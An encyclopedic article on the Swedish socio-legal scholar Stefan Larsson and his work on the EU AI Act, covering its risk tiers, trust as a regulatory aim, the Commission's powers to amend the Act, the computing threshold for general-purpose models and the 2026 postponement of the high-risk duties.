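# Stefan Larsson on trust in AI and the EU AI Act's risk-based approach

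## Stefan Larsson, his public role in Sweden, and the AI Act in outline

Stefan Larsson is a Swedish lawyer and sociologist of law who studies how societies govern artificial intelligence. Much of his recent work concerns the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that the EU judges to be riskier. It also aims to promote "trustworthy AI", the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Larsson writes about the trust the Act is meant to produce and the difficulty of writing durable law for a technology that keeps changing.

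In September 2026 Lund University listed Larsson as senior lecturer and associate professor in technology and social change. He has a law degree and two doctorates, one in sociology of law and one in spatial planning. His department is part of Lund's engineering faculty, and he leads its AI and Society research group, which the university describes as studying trust and transparency in autonomous and AI-driven technologies. In his slides for *Norms and adaptive technologies* (2025), Larsson divides the group's work into two areas, one covering consumer trust, chatbots and AI regulation and the other covering the norms of human-robot interaction, including care. Several members, including Kasia Söderlund, Charlotte Högberg and Laetitia Tanqueray, have written or edited publications with him. He also heads The AI Welfare State with the media scholar Anne Kaun and the political scientist Malin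 Rönnblom. Lönnqvist (2025) reports that it is one of five research clusters with funding from WASP-HS, a national programme on the effects of AI on people and society.

A doctrinal lawyer reads the AI Act to find out what it requires, such as whether a given hiring tool counts as high-risk, which article applies, and how that article fits with data protection law. A socio-legal scholar needs those answers too, but treats law as one of several forces that steer behaviour, alongside markets, professional habits, technical standards and everyday norms. The scholar therefore also asks who got to write the rule, whether the people it binds can follow it, and whether any authority knows enough to check. Larsson described his interest in these terms in a 2018 note on a research stay, where he wrote about how digital platforms affect markets and everyday life, and what room they leave for supervision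 in fields like consumer rights and privacy.

Larsson's article *The Socio-Legal Relevance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a problem that statutory interpretation alone will not settle. A system that learns from human data takes on the values and social structures in the data, an effect he calls mirroring. If the result is discriminatory, someone has to answer for a bias that no programmer wrote. The article also lists seven aspects of transparency to consider alongside "explainable AI", computer scientists' term for methods that make a model's output intelligible. Medicine is another case where interpreting the law is not enough. "The whole approach is based on trust", he told AI Lund, the university's AI network, pointing out that patients in a weak position let others do risky things to them. A law can oblige a hospital to inform patients, but studies of people are needed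 to find out whether the information gives them good reason to trust the system. Much of Larsson's work on regulation is conceptual, however. Arguments from policy documents and theory can expose a gap in a rule, but they cannot establish how often it affects people.

### Press, radio and advice

Swedish journalists turned to Larsson most when the Act was in the news. Lund University logs nine media appearances for him between May 2023 and March 2026, six of them from October 2023 to March 2024, when EU negotiators settled the text and the European Parliament passed it. The radio channel P1 interviewed him on 27 October 2023 about the EU's difficulty in agreeing on a law while the technology advanced. The business programme *Ekonomiekot* asked him about the British AI Safety Summit on 1 November, and the science news asked him about German and French resistance to the rules on 17 November.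 He was on the current-affairs programme *Studio Ett* on 13 March 2024, the day of the vote in Parliament, and appeared as AI expert in public television's Nobel studio that December. The log gives only titles and dates, so it shows what journalists wanted him for but not what he told them.

On 17 November 2023, according to Lund University, the government agency Tillväxtanalys, which evaluates growth policy, published Larsson's 63-page Swedish report on generative AI and the AI Act. *Reglering av AI* (2023), subtitled "too little too late, or too much too early?" in translation, treats the Act as a case of the pacing problem, the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law. The agency wanted lessons for Swedish business in general, and it chose the Act because a single law was about to apply rules of very different strictness to a technology used in most industries. In March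 2024, Larsson published a shorter piece for lawyers in the Bar Association's journal *Advokaten*, *Mellan juridisk fixering och flexibilitet i den europeiska AI-förordningen* (2024), "between legal fixity and flexibility in the European AI Act". The abstract of a talk he gave to Danish engineers, *Foundation models in AI and the European regulation of a moving target*, summarizes his argument that legislators lack clear concepts for what they are regulating, so they fix some things now and leave the details for later.

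Larsson has written less for a general readership. Lund University lists a 2024 article whose title means "AI: neither saviour nor destroyer", and an opinion piece the same year on the debate page of the business daily *Dagens industri*. On 6 August 2024 he was one of nine contributors to an article in the daily *Dagens Nyheter* headlined "Sweden must take back power over the algorithms". Most of the nine had also worked on a book about AI in public administration, launched in Swedish that May. Its English edition, Vinge and Fjaestad's collection *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), was co-published by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a Brussels think tank. Larsson updated his chapter for it, on the Act as the regulator of a moving target. Rasmus Kull, Johannes Mikkonen, Artturi Pura and Ella Välimäki, not Larsson, wrote FEPS's study on a similar theme, *AI, automation, and public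 authority*, published on 4 November 2026.

Larsson began advising public bodies before his media work. The biography in his *Socio-Legal Relevance of AI* (2019) describes him as scientific adviser to the Swedish Consumer Agency and head of the digital society programme at the think tank Fores. A state committee on media literacy published his *Vad innebär digitalisering och autonoma teknologier för individer och samhälle?* (2020) in its anthology on disinformation, propaganda and online hate. More recently, the customs service and the data protection authority have visited his group in Lund, and in March 2026 he and Kaun spoke to eSam, a body through which Swedish agencies cooperate on digital matters.

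The most substantial official text with Larsson's name on it is Lund University's *Yttrande över Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler* (2021), a response to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Swedish ministries send important proposals out for comment, and the university answered this one in June 2021. Johan Axhamn, a senior lecturer at Lund's business school, wrote the response, and Larsson was one of six members of the AI Lund network who took part. The university supported the risk-based approach as a way to keep the rules proportionate. Its main complaint was that the definition of AI included logic-based and statistical methods and seemed to have hardly any limit. Citing Larsson's own work, it argued that AI has been the name of a shifting research field for some seventy years and makes a poor foundation for a large body of rules. If nearly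 everything is AI, it added, a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI produces so many notices that they can no longer pick out the systems that might harm them. The university proposed adding autonomy to the definition.

The university also objected to the draft's demand for training data "free of errors and complete". It doubted that anyone could achieve this, and thought the demand might give firms a reason to keep collecting sensitive data. It warned that leaving some penalties to the member states could tempt companies to settle where enforcement was mildest. It also wanted firmer limits on the Commission's power to extend the law's lists by delegated act, a rule by which the Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of an EU law. The Act as adopted includes "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition and asks for error-free data only "to the best extent possible".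 These changes partly vindicate the criticism, but they are weak evidence of Lund's influence, because the OECD's definition already referred to autonomy, as the university pointed out.

Lund University's later response, *Yttrande över SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), criticised the roadmap of Sweden's AI Commission for never defining AI, for in effect equating it with large language models, and for being defensive about EU law when the real issue was how to regulate, not whether to. The criticisms sound like Larsson's, and he is listed as the contact, but the university credits the text to unnamed members of the AI Lund network, so his authorship is uncertain.

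His work outside Sweden runs partly through the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, whose Europe Technology Policy Council gives technical advice to the EU institutions. According to Lund University, he co-wrote *The EU AI Act and the Wager on Trustworthy AI*, an article by council members in the ACM's magazine. They argue that detailed explanations of single decisions may convince professionals but will not be enough for the public, and that rules on AI need social scientists as well as engineers. The university also lists a 2025 policy brief for the council's subcommittee on autonomous systems about the systemic risks of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

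### How the Act works

The AI Act is essentially a product safety law. It applies to providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and to deployers, who use one in their work. It also applies to companies outside the EU whose systems are used within the EU. In his chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad's collection, Larsson names four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and none.

The Act bans unacceptable uses, such as AI that influences people without their awareness and distorts their behaviour in a way that seriously harms them. High-risk systems, typically software that ranks job applicants, may go on the market only if they meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Their providers must assess them before sale and throughout their use, and attach the CE mark, the sign of conformity also found on toys and electrical goods. Larsson thinks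 this may be the most important category in the law, since so much depends on whether a system falls within it. Limited-risk systems carry a duty of transparency, so a company with a customer-service chatbot must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The lowest category contains the many systems that the Act barely regulates, such as one that suggests books based on earlier purchases. However, the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has its own rules for recommendations on those platforms.

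Two publications with Larsson's name on them describe the logic of this scheme differently. According to the ACM article, the Act regulates only the effects of AI products on people's lives, not AI technology as such. In his own chapter, Larsson notes that the Commission chose in its 2021 impact assessment to regulate the technology in its high-risk applications, rather than harmful behaviour involving any technology. Each account is right about part of the law. The use of a product determines how strict the duties are, but the duties apply only if the product counts as AI, so a firm that can keep its software outside the definition avoids them all. Lund's objection to the definition in 2021 therefore mattered for which products the law would cover.

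General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, are hard to place on a scale of uses because they have no particular use. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not address generative AI explicitly. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the legislative process, and Parliament's version of June 2023 was the first to deal with such models properly. France, Germany and Italy reportedly wanted them left out. The Act nevertheless covers them, under separate rules in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some documentation duties. The upper tier adds heavier obligations for models with "systemic risk". Larsson and Hildén explain in *Flip or Flop?* (2025) that this means possible negative effects on areas such as public health, security and fundamental rights. Whether a model falls in this tier depends mainly on the total computing power used to train it, and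 the threshold can change.

Supervision is divided the same way, with national authorities overseeing most high-risk systems and the AI Office, a new body within the European Commission, overseeing general-purpose models. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and a provider who follows one is presumed to have met the law. Larsson expects the national authorities to be unevenly prepared. The field ranges from discrimination to medical care and financial markets, so no single agency can master all of it, and he concludes that the authorities will have to cooperate and do a lot of interpreting on their own.

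The Act applies in stages. Under the original 2024 timetable, the bans applied from February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force, and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The remaining parts were to follow in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU has since changed the timetable, so the duties for high-risk systems may not begin on the dates originally set.

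## Trust as an aim of regulation: policy documents, argument and surveys

Under Article 1 of the AI Act, one purpose of the law is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. This combines two aims, that AI systems should deserve trust and that people should use more of them. EU officials and their advisers had linked these aims since 2018, when the EU had only strategies and guidelines on AI. Larsson traced the link through those documents in work published from 2019 to 2021, and in 2024 he and several colleagues used it as part of an argument for the Act.

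### From ethics guidelines to law

Larsson's 2019 essay on the socio-legal relevance of AI deals mainly with research and known failures, and only in passing with policy documents. Its cases include a tool American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, image databases that show women in kitchens and men out hunting, and fatal crashes of self-driving cars. Larsson concluded from these cases that trust in a system depends on a suitable level of transparency, a clear division of responsibility, and signs that the system does not reinforce social prejudice. This inference is reasonable, but he did not compare people's trust in systems that meet these conditions with their trust in systems that do not. Such a comparison could bring surprises, since he wrote that fatal crashes would affect people's trust in self-driving cars even if the cars proved safer than human drivers. Making a technology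 safer may therefore not be enough to make people trust it.

In the essay, Larsson also described "ethics" as a kind of proxy, a word that engineers, companies and social scientists could use to discuss AI together. He expected regulation, industry standards and certification to replace it, and wrote that principles without processes are "ineffectual".

At that point the EU had mostly principles. The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 discussed trust under the heading of an ethical and legal framework, and its plan with the member states that December set the goal of being a world leader in "ethical, trusted AI". In April 2019 a group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that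 set out options for legislation.

Larsson studied the guidelines and the White Paper in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines* (2020), with a short comparison with China and Japan. He found that the guidelines set out many principles but few procedures. The expert group had left legal questions aside, although EU law already covered some of its requirements, such as privacy and non-discrimination, and it was often unclear how the guidelines and the law should fit together. He also drew attention to the White Paper's plan for an "ecosystem of trust", which the Commission presented as a policy objective in itself. The Commission also hoped that clear rules would build trust among consumers and businesses and so speed up the use of AI. It therefore treated trust as both an end and a means. The distinction matters because a government that only wants more people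 to use AI could try to reassure them without making any system safer.

Larsson also asked why so many organisations had started with ethics instead of law. Researchers had counted 84 sets of AI principles by 2019, nearly all of them recent. Some critics think the purpose was to avoid regulation. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff argues that companies' voluntary commitments discourage binding rules. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the EU's own expert group, called its work "ethics washing" and wrote that industry representatives and their allies had toned down proposed bans on uses such as autonomous weapons. Larsson accepts that companies have this motive, but he thinks the speed of technical change may matter just as much, because good laws had to wait for research on AI's harms to catch up. China's 2017 development plan fits his explanation, as it scheduled initial ethical norms for 2020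 and further codification by 2025.

Larsson added a way to tell the explanations apart. If the guidelines were an early response to a fast-moving technology, procedures and laws should follow as a matter of course. If they were industry's substitute for law, the move to procedures would meet considerable resistance. Both explanations have some support. The Commission proposed the Act only fourteen months after the White Paper, but the dispute over general-purpose models looks like the resistance he described.

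Larsson's book chapter *AI in the EU* (2021) returns to the same two EU documents and compares the White Paper with a 2019 report by Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The White Paper had only two classes of risk. An application would count as high-risk if it belonged to a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and its use was likely to create significant risks. Critics objected that this would miss targeted advertising and recommendation systems, which can manipulate consumers or influence elections from sectors that look harmless. The German commission proposed five levels, with stricter duties as the potential for harm rises and a possible ban at the top. The Act's four levels are closer to the German model than to the White Paper, though this does not prove that the European Commission borrowed from it.

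Larsson also argues in the chapter that it takes procedures as well as principles to produce AI that citizens, authorities and businesses will trust enough to use and invest in. He wants supervisory authorities to develop methods for auditing the AI behind things like personalised advertising and pricing, and mentions the German proposal for a national centre of expertise to help them.

### Trust in the member states' strategies

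Larsson, Ingram Bogusz and Andersson Schwarz (2020) edited *Human-Centred AI in the EU*, an anthology on how far the member states had adopted the aim of trustworthy AI. Other researchers wrote the country chapters, and the computer scientist Fredrik Heintz, a member of the EU's expert group, added a commentary. The European Liberal Forum, the foundation of the liberal ALDE party, published the anthology with support from Fores. The contributors examined the AI strategies of eight member states and Norway for ideas from three EU documents: the ethics guidelines, the expert group's 33 recommendations on policy and investment, and the White Paper, which came too late to influence most of the strategies.

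The editors concluded that the guidelines had a substantial effect on later strategies and that the recommendations had less. Norway and Portugal explicitly adopted parts of the guidelines. The Czech strategy approached the same values mainly through growth and competitiveness. Finland, Sweden and Denmark also emphasised trust and transparency, but in strategies published before the final guidelines appeared. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence of EU influence, since governments with similar political traditions may choose the same words anyway.

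A strategy also states only what a government intends to do. The Dutch strategy promised to improve data security and promote human rights, but the chapter on the Netherlands describes two public cases in which the authorities used inaccurate algorithmic tools to detect benefit fraud. The editors note similar overreach in the Nordic countries, in areas such as family welfare. They suggest that public arguments about these failures could be a good sign, because people are holding the state to its stated values.

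Larsson and colleagues also give economic reasons why governments might want trustworthy AI. It could help Europe compete with the United States and China, and attract firms to settle in the EU, where they are more likely to follow its rules. People who trust how their data is handled may also share more of it, which would leave fewer gaps in the data that AI learns from. These mechanisms are plausible, but the editors offer no measurements of them. In January 2026 the EESC, a committee that advises the EU institutions, still said that Europe's competitive advantage lay in combining technological progress with protecting dignity and rights.

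### The wager on trust

*The EU AI Act and the Wager on Trustworthy AI*, which Larsson wrote in 2024 with Alejandro Bellogín and other members of the ACM's European policy council, makes the fullest argument for regulating AI to create trust. It notes that many people, particularly in Europe, are sceptical of AI and autonomous systems and prefer to wait and see. It argues that for the technology to deliver its benefits, those who build and use it need rules within which they can act responsibly. The Act provides these rules by turning the expert group's idea of trustworthy AI into legal duties. In this account, systems that fulfil the duties deserve more trust, people become more confident, and society can then accept the beneficial uses. The word "wager" fits because the costs of regulation come early and the trust comes later, if at all.

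The argument starts from European scepticism about AI, but the evidence given for it is weak. The authors cite a 2021 item from the American radio programme *Marketplace*, headlined "Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves". A news item about one technology, published before ChatGPT, is poor evidence of what Europeans think about AI in general. Europeans may well be sceptical, but the argument depends on what they are sceptical about. Someone who doubts that a car can handle a busy junction wants better engineering, while someone who fears that an employer's software will reject them unfairly may want a law.

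Rules lead to better systems only if they target the real risks and firms can tell what the law will require. The authors question whether the rules for general-purpose models meet either condition, and call it "quite a leap" to infer danger from computing power.

The claim that better systems lead to public trust is the hardest to defend. The article itself observes that people allow human drivers to make mistakes but seem to have zero tolerance for mistakes by AI. That fits what Larsson wrote in 2019 about fatal crashes.

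### Trust in the system, its maker and its supervisors

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in a system, in the company or authority behind it, or in the law and the people who enforce it. A patient whose hospital uses AI to read X-rays may believe that the software is accurate but suspect its maker of misusing her data. Another patient may know nothing about the software or the company and assume that an inspector has checked both. Better information about the software's accuracy would not reassure the first patient, and the second would probably not read it.

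In his commentary in the 2020 anthology, Heintz writes that he wants humans to remain responsible for AI systems, because a system has nothing to lose and nobody can punish it. We trust a pilot, he argues, mainly because the pilot wants to survive as much as we do. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) note in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that some philosophers go further and hold that AI can be reliable but not an object of trust, because it has no intentions. If these philosophers are right, trust in AI is always trust in the people and institutions around it.

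The Act relies on institutions. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024) describes the CE mark as a shortcut that lets people rely on a high-risk system without examining it themselves, with regulators overseeing the certification. Yet *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for trust between people or in institutions. Trust was a policy objective in the White Paper, but in the Act it has become a standard that products can meet whether or not anyone trusts them.

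Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, make the most developed objection to this approach, writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal and AI in public services. In their reading, the proposal treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and largely leaves developers to decide what is acceptable. For many high-risk systems, developers could either check themselves or bring in an outside auditor. But a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable is weak evidence that the people exposed to it would agree. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for the people the system makes decisions about.

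Laux and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. People can trust a bad system blindly or distrust a good one, and groups that have suffered discrimination may have good reason to doubt official assurances. A sensible policy would therefore try to match trust to what a system deserves, rather than just raise it. They add that trustworthiness has to be maintained through controls, communication and accountability, so no one can settle it before a product goes on sale. This matters especially in public services, where citizens often cannot choose a provider that does not use AI.

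Their objection applies only partly to the Act as adopted. The law still has a test of acceptable remaining risk, so who makes that judgment is still an open question. But it also has rules on monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents, which makes it harder to argue that the Act treats trustworthiness as settled at launch. The three scholars reviewed 71 articles on trust and AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, and favour more public participation as a remedy, for example by putting laypeople on boards that assess the risks. Larsson's 2021 chapter is fairly close to this. He writes that a society decides what is fair partly through deliberation and not only through expert optimisation, and he cites a proposal that public agencies invite comments on their automated systems. The "Wager" article puts more weight on interdisciplinary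 advice and educating the public.

In a 2021 paper cited in "Wager", Bran Knowles and John Richards call instead for a public system of regulation built on traceable documentation and AI that outsiders can audit. Most people have no time to study explanations and rely on someone competent to do it, just as most airline passengers rely on someone else to read the maintenance log. This is a more convincing account of how the public comes to trust complicated technology, but it makes the Act's success depend on supervisors whom Larsson expects to be unevenly prepared. It is also harder to apply to the state's own use of AI, because after a scandal like the Dutch benefit cases, citizens may not be reassured by checks from another public authority.

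### What surveys can show about cause

Policy documents can show that the EU wanted trust, but testing whether regulation creates it requires evidence about people. Research on technological risks has found a strong correlation between trust in institutions and willingness to accept risks. Laux and colleagues explain that the direction of cause is less clear. Trust in regulators may lead people to accept a technology, or people who already like the technology may both accept its risks and think well of its regulators. In the first case, the Act can raise acceptance only if people trust the Act itself. In the second, their experience of AI and general attitude to it will matter more than the law.

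A single survey cannot separate these possibilities. If Swedes who know about the AI Act trust AI more than Swedes who do not, the law may have reassured them, or they may be better educated, use AI more or have more confidence in public authorities generally. Asking people whether regulation would increase their trust records only how they expect to react, and they may welcome a law in principle but feel no different once it applies.

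Repeated surveys would be more informative, particularly if they followed the same people before and after the duties took effect and compared them with people in similar countries outside the EU. The Act's staged timetable complicates this, because a survey taken before the high-risk duties apply can measure only reactions to the promise of regulation. In an experiment, researchers could also describe the same hiring tool to everyone and tell a randomly chosen half that it has passed a legal check. A difference between the groups would show that this information affects trust. It would not show that the check had improved the tool, and if the check was poor, the extra trust would be misplaced.

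## Legal analysis of the Act's risk levels and its room for later change

The AI Act's duties can affect trust only once companies know which duties apply to them. For most companies, this depends on whether their system counts as high-risk. Some systems do because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys, and others because Annex III of the Act lists their use. Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration, and lists particular uses in each, such as recruitment software.

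Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024) explain in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* that a company's obligations depend heavily on whether its system is on the list of high-risk uses. If it is, the company must meet all the high-risk requirements or risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whereas a company whose system is not listed faces light rules or only voluntary ones. This sharp divide follows from the Act's design as product safety law, in which a product either needs a CE mark or does not. The one exception is Article 6(3), which allows a provider to conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the use is listed, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

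In *Flexibly unpredictable?*, his chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad's collection, Larsson (2025) uses the term "evasive entrepreneurship" for firms that make avoiding a regulation their strategy. He thinks that a narrow definition of AI combined with costly duties would encourage this. The Act's high-risk list creates the same incentive, because companies can avoid the costlier duties by keeping their systems just outside it.

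### Predictability and adaptation

Larsson wrote the 2024 draft from a leaked version of the Act, with Jockum Hildén, research director at an institute for sustainable AI, and Kasia Söderlund. *Law, Innovation and Technology* published the finished article, *Implications of regulating a moving target* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2026), in March 2026. They argue that the Act's flexible parts make the law less predictable, and that people need the law to be predictable in order to trust it. They also object that these parts shift power to the Commission and the standards organisations.

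The case for predictability comes largely from Scandinavian legal thought. Alexander Peczenik counted it among the basic democratic values of a state governed by law, and the legal sociologist Vilhelm Aubert made securing people's expectations one of law's five main tasks. Writers on the pacing problem argue for flexibility. One of them, Gregory Mandel, points out that regulators may not understand a technology's risks until it has developed further.

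Larsson and colleagues treat predictability as a matter of degree and accept that old laws can apply to new things. Sweden still uses its Contracts Act of 1915, although business practices have changed enormously since then, because courts can interpret its general terms. Much of the AI Act, by contrast, is detailed, and where it is open-ended, the Commission and the standards bodies fill in the rules, which courts usually do.

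The authors identify points where the law may surprise a company, but they did not ask companies whether they feel less certain or invest less as a result. Their argument also mostly concerns trust in the law, not in AI systems.

### Who can change the rules

Voluntary codes are the mildest of the Act's flexible tools. Article 95 asks the AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct under which providers of systems that are not high-risk voluntarily follow some of the high-risk requirements. Such codes are quick to write and do little harm to legal certainty because nobody has to sign them. However, a company can ignore them when money is at stake. The distinction between voluntary and binding rules can also be unclear. For example, Sweden's financial regulator treats the European Banking Authority's guidelines as non-binding recommendations, yet expects firms to use all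 available means to follow them.

Delegated acts are binding, but Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) limits them to the "non-essential elements" of a law. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt them to add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Each can block the act or revoke the Commission's power, but cannot rewrite the text.

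The Commission adopts implementing acts when a law needs uniform conditions across the EU. It can use them to issue common specifications, which are technical rules that can stand in for missing standards. Committees of member-state representatives supervise these acts, and Parliament has no veto. The choice between implementing and delegated acts therefore also settles who controls the Commission. Larsson and colleagues cite the EU lawyer Paul Craig's point that the Council may prefer implementing acts, and Parliament delegated ones, for this reason.

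Article 51 allows the Commission to classify an individual general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, even if the model falls below the Act's threshold for computing power. The 2024 draft describes this power, which was new in the leaked text, as a significant novelty.

Harmonised standards come from outside the EU institutions, mainly from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and cover subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Providers do not have to use them, but most probably will, because otherwise they must prove separately that a system meets each requirement. Private organisations led by industry therefore decide much of what the requirements mean in practice, and consumer groups, trade unions and small firms have little insight into their work. It is also unclear how far the EU's Court of Justice can review a standard. Larsson and colleagues cite Michael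 Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's view that CEN and CENELEC may be the most important actors in carrying out the Act, although the Commission's 2021 proposal never mentioned them.

Larsson overstates the Commission's powers on one point. His 2025 chapter says the Commission can change the definition of AI later through delegated or implementing acts. That was true of the 2021 proposal, which listed AI techniques in an annex that the Commission could amend, but it is not true of the Act as adopted. Article 97 names every provision under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, and Article 3, which contains the definition, is not among them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not add it. Implementing acts cannot amend a law. The Commission can publish guidelines on how to read the definition, but only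 Parliament and the Council can change it.

The Commission's power to amend Annex III treats the list as "non-essential", which seems odd if the list decides which companies bear the Act's main duties. Larsson and colleagues argue that what a regulation covers is arguably an essential element of it. If the Court of Justice agreed, it could annul all or part of the Act. They think this is unlikely, and Article 7 gives a good reason. Parliament and the Council chose the eight areas and the required level of risk, so the Commission only fills in the details of a political choice already made. This reasoning is weaker where the risk concerns fundamental rights, because judging whether one tool harms workers' privacy as much as another is hardly a technical measurement.

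A company that wanted to test the point would also face procedural obstacles. To challenge the Act itself, it would have had to show that the law concerned it directly and individually, and the two-month deadline has long passed. It would more likely challenge a later delegated act that added its product to the list.

### A workplace tool joins the list

Suppose a company releases a tool in March 2028 that writes shop rotas from forecasts of customer demand. Annex III covers software that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. The tool uses neither, so the company treats it as outside Annex III. The company trained it on old rotas from a dozen retailers, which have since deleted the originals. In 2029 researchers find that the tool gives the fewest hours to parents of young children, and the Commission adds rota software to Annex III's employment area.

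The company now has to show where its data came from, how it prepared the data and what it did to detect bias. It can still test the tool's output, but it cannot reconstruct records it never kept about data that no longer exists. Larsson and colleagues describe compliance in such cases as highly difficult and sometimes impossible, even if the duties begin a year or two after the listing. The company may have to retrain the tool on new data or take it off the market. But the list is flexible so that people like the shop workers can be protected without waiting for a new law.

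Article 111(2), as amended in 2026, exempts systems of this kind that were on the market before 2 December 2027, until their design changes significantly. If the company had sold even one copy by then, it could keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The tool from March 2028 is not exempt, so its maker depends on any transition period the Commission includes in the delegated act. The exemption protects companies better against the original list than against later additions to it.

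### Two models and the computing threshold

The Act's main test for general-purpose models is the amount of computation used to train them. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

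The larger model's developer can calculate before training begins whether the model will meet the computing-power criterion. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. The smaller model's developer can release its model without any such duty. If thousands of businesses then build services on that model, the Commission may designate it as posing systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of users, but they give no formula that would have let the developer predict the designation. Once the model is designated, its developer must run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattacks.

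Larsson and colleagues think that this discretion is hard to reconcile with legal certainty and at worst comes close to retroactive lawmaking, in which a new rule attaches consequences to things people have already done. That description fits the rota tool better than the smaller model, because nobody can document data that has been lost. The smaller model's designation is hard to predict, but its developer can still test and secure the model after it is finished.

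*The EU AI Act and the Wager on Trustworthy AI* also questions the threshold itself, because it doubts that more computing power means more risk. It adds that the Commission's freedom to change the criteria may suit the way AI evolves but makes the law less predictable. An example in Larsson's 2025 chapter supports the doubt about computing power. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, shook stock markets in January 2025 by performing well even though its developer had limited access to the hardware available to American companies. If good models need less and less computing, a fixed threshold will miss some of them. This is also the best argument for letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a smaller model, even though those powers make the law harder to predict.

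The "Wager" article misprints the threshold as operations per second. The Act counts the total number of operations used in training, regardless of how fast the computer performs them. A cluster that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days, and a cluster a tenth as fast would reach it in about four months. The Act would treat models trained on either cluster alike.

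### Too rigid, or not really based on risk

Other critics think the Act is too rigid. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), Thibault Schrepel argues that delaying rigid rules does not improve them, and that the law needs built-in ways to track its effects and adjust. In Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, he objects that the Act freezes the definition of AI and allows delegated acts to modify only the annexes. He would keep liability and fundamental rights in the main law and let technical matters, such as limits on computing power, change more easily. He is right about the definition, but Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to change the computing threshold, which is in the body of the Act, not an annex.

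In *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, Defossez and Napier (2026) criticize the Act's risk categories. They argue that static classification encourages companies to arrange their products around the category boundaries, and that enforcement comes too late, as a kind of "regulatory firefighting". They consider the continuous risk management required by Article 9 sound in theory, but it operates within the static categories and cannot make up for their weakness.

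These critics and Larsson's group are partly describing different parts of the Act. Only Parliament and the Council can change the definition of AI and the eight areas, by amending the Act, but the Commission can change the uses within each area and the computing threshold. A harmful use of AI outside the eight areas would therefore be an example of the rigidity that Defossez and Napier describe, while the rota tool is an example of the unpredictability that worries Larsson. Making the whole Act easier to change would reduce the rigidity but increase the unpredictability for companies like the rota tool's maker.

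Martin Ebers, another legal scholar, supports regulation based on risk but doubts that the Act follows that principle. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he objects that the Act sorts systems into predefined categories with little empirical evidence about their risks and without weighing those risks against the benefits. On this view, whether the rota tool is on the list may be a poor guide to how much harm it does. Ebers thinks the Act's mechanisms for later change can fix much of this, whereas Larsson and his co-authors treat some of the same flexibility as a drawback.

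### The digital omnibus and the late standards

The dates turned out to be less predictable than the 2024 timetable suggested. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than fixed final dates. Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept the final dates, which made the start more predictable. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

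Even so, the amending regulation entered into force only on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays in standards, common specifications and guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities. The law firm Cooley points out that the postponement does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which already applied, and that the AI Office's enforcement powers kept their start date of 2 August 2026.

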